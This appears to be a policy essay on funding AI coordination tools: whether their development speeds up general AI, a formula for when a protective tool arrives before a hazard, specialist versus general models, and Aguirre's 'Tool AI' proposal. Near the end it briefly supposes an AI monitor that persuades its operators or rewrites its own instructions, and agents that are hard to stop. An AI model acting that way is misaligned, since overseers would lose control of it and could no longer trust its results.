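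The money's direct effect on general AI looks very small. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on advancing AI, according to Aguirre (2023). Suppose the figure is $200 billion, and that ARIA spent its whole £49.8 million, or about $65 million, on general AI in a single year. If progress rises in proportion to spending, general AI would advance about 0.03% faster, a gain of just under three hours over the year.

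Attention is harder to estimate because it isn't proportional to the grant. If an AI mediator helped settle a famous dispute, the publicity could attract far more investment than the mediator cost. Forethought similarly suggests that a successful demonstration can interest companies in a neglected tool. Most of the new investment would go to similar tools, and some to the general models underneath them.

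Drawing talent into coordination tools probably slows general AI less than one might expect. Forethought wants many of the recruits to come from the existential-risk field, and most of those people weren't speeding up general AI. If a safety researcher spends a year on a negotiation tool, that year comes out of safety research, and general AI development doesn't slow. Hiring engineers from AI companies would do more to slow general AI, but would be much more expensive.

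Forethought's account of peripheral tools leaves out data, tests and training methods, which matter more than money or staff for some tools. A scaffold that helps two firms negotiate would give general developers little they could reuse. But training a model on a million simulated bargaining sessions would develop its skills in planning, persuasion and guessing what other people want, which a general agent also needs. So the same tool can be peripheral or not, depending on how its developers build it. Forethought's view is convincing for purpose-built tools and most scaffolds, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for models fine-tuned on a large scale.

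Forethought accepts that some applications, such as automated research, will have a real effect on general progress. In those cases, it would weigh the benefit of having the application sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if AI progress came later. It expects the downside of holding back to grow as AI applications do more of the world's important work.

Elsewhere it says that one reason to prefer scaffolds to systems trained end to end is that people can see more easily what a scaffolded system is doing. It also warns that reinforcement learning seems more likely to give a system goals its makers didn't intend. A funder who followed this advice would avoid the fine-tuned tools whose spillover is most uncertain, but would depend almost completely on other people's models.

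### The timing arithmetic

Spillover matters to a protective programme mainly through its effect on the order in which things arrive. Suppose that a hazard, such as software that lets amateurs design a dangerous virus, is due *g* months before the tool that would help governments manage it. A programme brings the tool forward by *a* months, but spillover also brings the hazard forward by *s* months. The tool comes first only if

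*a* > *g* + *s*

If a hazard would otherwise arrive four months before the tool, and a programme brings the tool forward by six months, the result depends on how much the work also speeds up the hazard. The tool arrives a month before the hazard if this spillover is one month, but a month after it if the spillover is three months.

The programme may still have helped in the second case, because it shortened the period in which the hazard exists without the tool from four months to one. That period lasts *g* − *a* + *s* months, so it shortens whenever *a* is greater than *s*. But the world loses three months of every other kind of preparation. If governments were three months from finishing a law against the hazard when it arrived, the programme may have done more harm than good.

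Spillovers from different programmes also add up. Suppose ten programmes each speed up a different tool by six months, and each brings the hazard forward by 0.3 months. A funder looking only at its own programme would see a comfortable margin, since six months is well above the 4.3 needed. But together the ten bring the hazard forward by three months, and all ten tools arrive too late. This coordination problem among funders is a more serious objection to calling the spillovers "very small" than any single estimate, although it holds only if the small effects all bring the hazard forward.

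The formula needs to change for tools that depend on general AI, because spillover brings them forward too. If a scaffold's own developers save *b* months and general progress speeds up by *s* months, the tool arrives *b* + *s* months sooner and the hazard *s* months sooner. Since *s* cancels out, the tool comes first if *b* is greater than *g*. Spillover is not harmless just because it preserves the order, since everyone still has less time before the hazard arrives.

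Governments also have to adopt the tool, which can take longer than any of these periods. If adoption takes *u* months once the tool works, the condition becomes *a* > *g* + *s* + *u*. With a gap of four months, a spillover of one month and an adoption time of a year, the programme must bring the tool forward by more than 17 months. CTBTO analysts began using NET-VISA nine years after the project started. For a treaty tool, persuading users early has no spillover and could help more than any plausible improvement in the software.

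### Whether general models will overtake the specialists

Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models trail specialised forecasters by about six months. If that is right, a programme to build a better forecaster can't bring a given level of skill forward by much more than six months, because a general model would reach that level by then anyway. In practice the gain would be smaller, because companies are already building specialist forecasters without help. If a hazard were due four months before the tool, even a six-month gain would put the tool first only if spillover from the programme into general capability brought the hazard forward by less than two months.

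Mathematics offers an example of general models catching up with specialised systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025 a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general model, worked from the ordinary wording of the problems within the students' time limit. It solved five of the six and scored 35 points, enough for gold, and an experimental general model from OpenAI got the same score.

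This was only a partial defeat for specialised work. AlphaProof already contained a language model, and DeepMind gave the 2025 version of Gemini extra training on theorem proving and a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, material that specialists would also have wanted. A general model could likewise soon overtake a specialised coordination tool, helped by the data that a funder had paid to collect for that tool.

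Machine learning methods that can use ever more computing power have tended, over time, to beat methods designed for one field. The Institute for Progress calls this pattern the "bitter lesson", but argues that specialised models are useful now and that people shouldn't go without them while they wait to find out whether language models live up to their promise. This argument is stronger for protective tools than for science, because a protective tool may only have to be better than general models for a few critical months.

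Catching up is also likely to be slower in some fields than in others. Language models had an advantage in mathematics because people write proofs down, whereas seismic recordings and economic series are numbers. Xu and colleagues conclude that current evidence doesn't establish that language models can extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised models. They cite one study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. In any case, a general agent might use a detector like NET-VISA instead of replacing it, as AI agents in laboratories already use specialised scientific models.

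Size alone doesn't make a general model a good forecaster either. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) was trained on the outcomes of past events and made better forecasts than a general model with 235 billion. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) makes a related point in its title. The catch-up that Astral Codex Ten describes therefore probably depends on developers training general models for tasks like forecasting, not only on making them larger.

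Forethought and the Institute for Progress advise paying for data and tests, but this doesn't fully solve the problem of spillover into general capability. Data and tests stay useful because general developers can use them, so for language-based tools the longest-lasting investments are also the most likely to spill over. This applies to forecasting questions and records of negotiations, but mostly not to seismic data.

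### Building tools instead of general agents

One way out of this difficulty is to hold back general AI while tools continue to improve. Aguirre (2025) argues for this in *Keep the Future Human*, and proposes hard limits on computing power, stronger legal liability for developers and comprehensive safety standards. He is most concerned about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and says nobody should build them until they are guaranteed to be secure.

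Aguirre considers systems with only one of three qualities (autonomy, generality and high capability) the least problematic. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable at a single game. He considers systems with two of the qualities more useful but riskier, and thinks they would need serious efforts to manage. He calls any system without all three "Tool AI", provided that people stay in control of it. For tools that act on their own, he wants a guarantee like those engineers use for other dangerous machines, with a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure.

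Aguirre thinks humanity would give up surprisingly little by stopping at AI tools. He accepts that slower progress in medicine would be a real loss. But he argues that if general AI has benefits that tools can't supply, people can still have them later, once it is safe, whereas a disaster can't be undone.

Coordination is one of his main examples of what tools could do. AI could model the incentives in a dispute, look for a path to an outcome everyone prefers, and help build the trust and commitments needed to get there. He also imagines AI as a neutral mediator between large groups who could all talk to it directly. He says current AI is "totally capable of doing this work", but that market incentives alone won't produce the tools. If he is right, coordination tools depend on general AI that already exists, and freezing general progress would do little to slow their development.

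Progress without general capability is plausible for mediation, where DeepMind's system for drafting group statements has done well with an older model. It is much less plausible for an AI auditor. Aguirre observes that driving looks like a narrow task but takes a great deal of knowledge about the world to do safely. Judging whether ten thousand company documents are genuine probably takes even more. He also admits in a note that pushing hard on any one of his scheme's three qualities (autonomy, generality and capability) tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one.

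Other people reject the trade altogether. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster AI largely because he expects it to bring medical progress, prosperity and a variety of products to billions of people alive today. A sharper version of the objection holds that removing the danger from general agents would also remove most of their value. On this view, an agent that can do many people's jobs is valuable because it can plan, act and adapt without supervision, and those abilities would also make it hard to stop.

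AlphaFold's record gives this some support. It nearly solved the problem of predicting protein structures, but that has not yet clearly increased drug testing, which depends on many other steps. An agent that could also run experiments, organise trials and deal with suppliers would probably do more for patients, but would be far more dangerous in the wrong hands.

The objection fits some coordination tools much better than others. An AI delegate that bargains for a government has to understand people, plan several moves ahead and sometimes act quickly, so a weaker delegate would be a worse one. A treaty monitor, by contrast, is useful partly because it is narrow. Its value comes from both sides accepting its results, and they are more likely to accept a system that they can inspect and that can do nothing else. Neither side would want a monitor that could persuade its operators or change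 its own instructions.

Aguirre's plan also needs the kind of cooperation that these tools are meant to make possible. Somebody would have to build at least some of the monitoring before limits on computing power could take effect. General AI will continue to advance during that work, and the builders have the best chance of staying out of that race if they start with chip controls, random checks and purpose-built detectors, which don't need a better language model.
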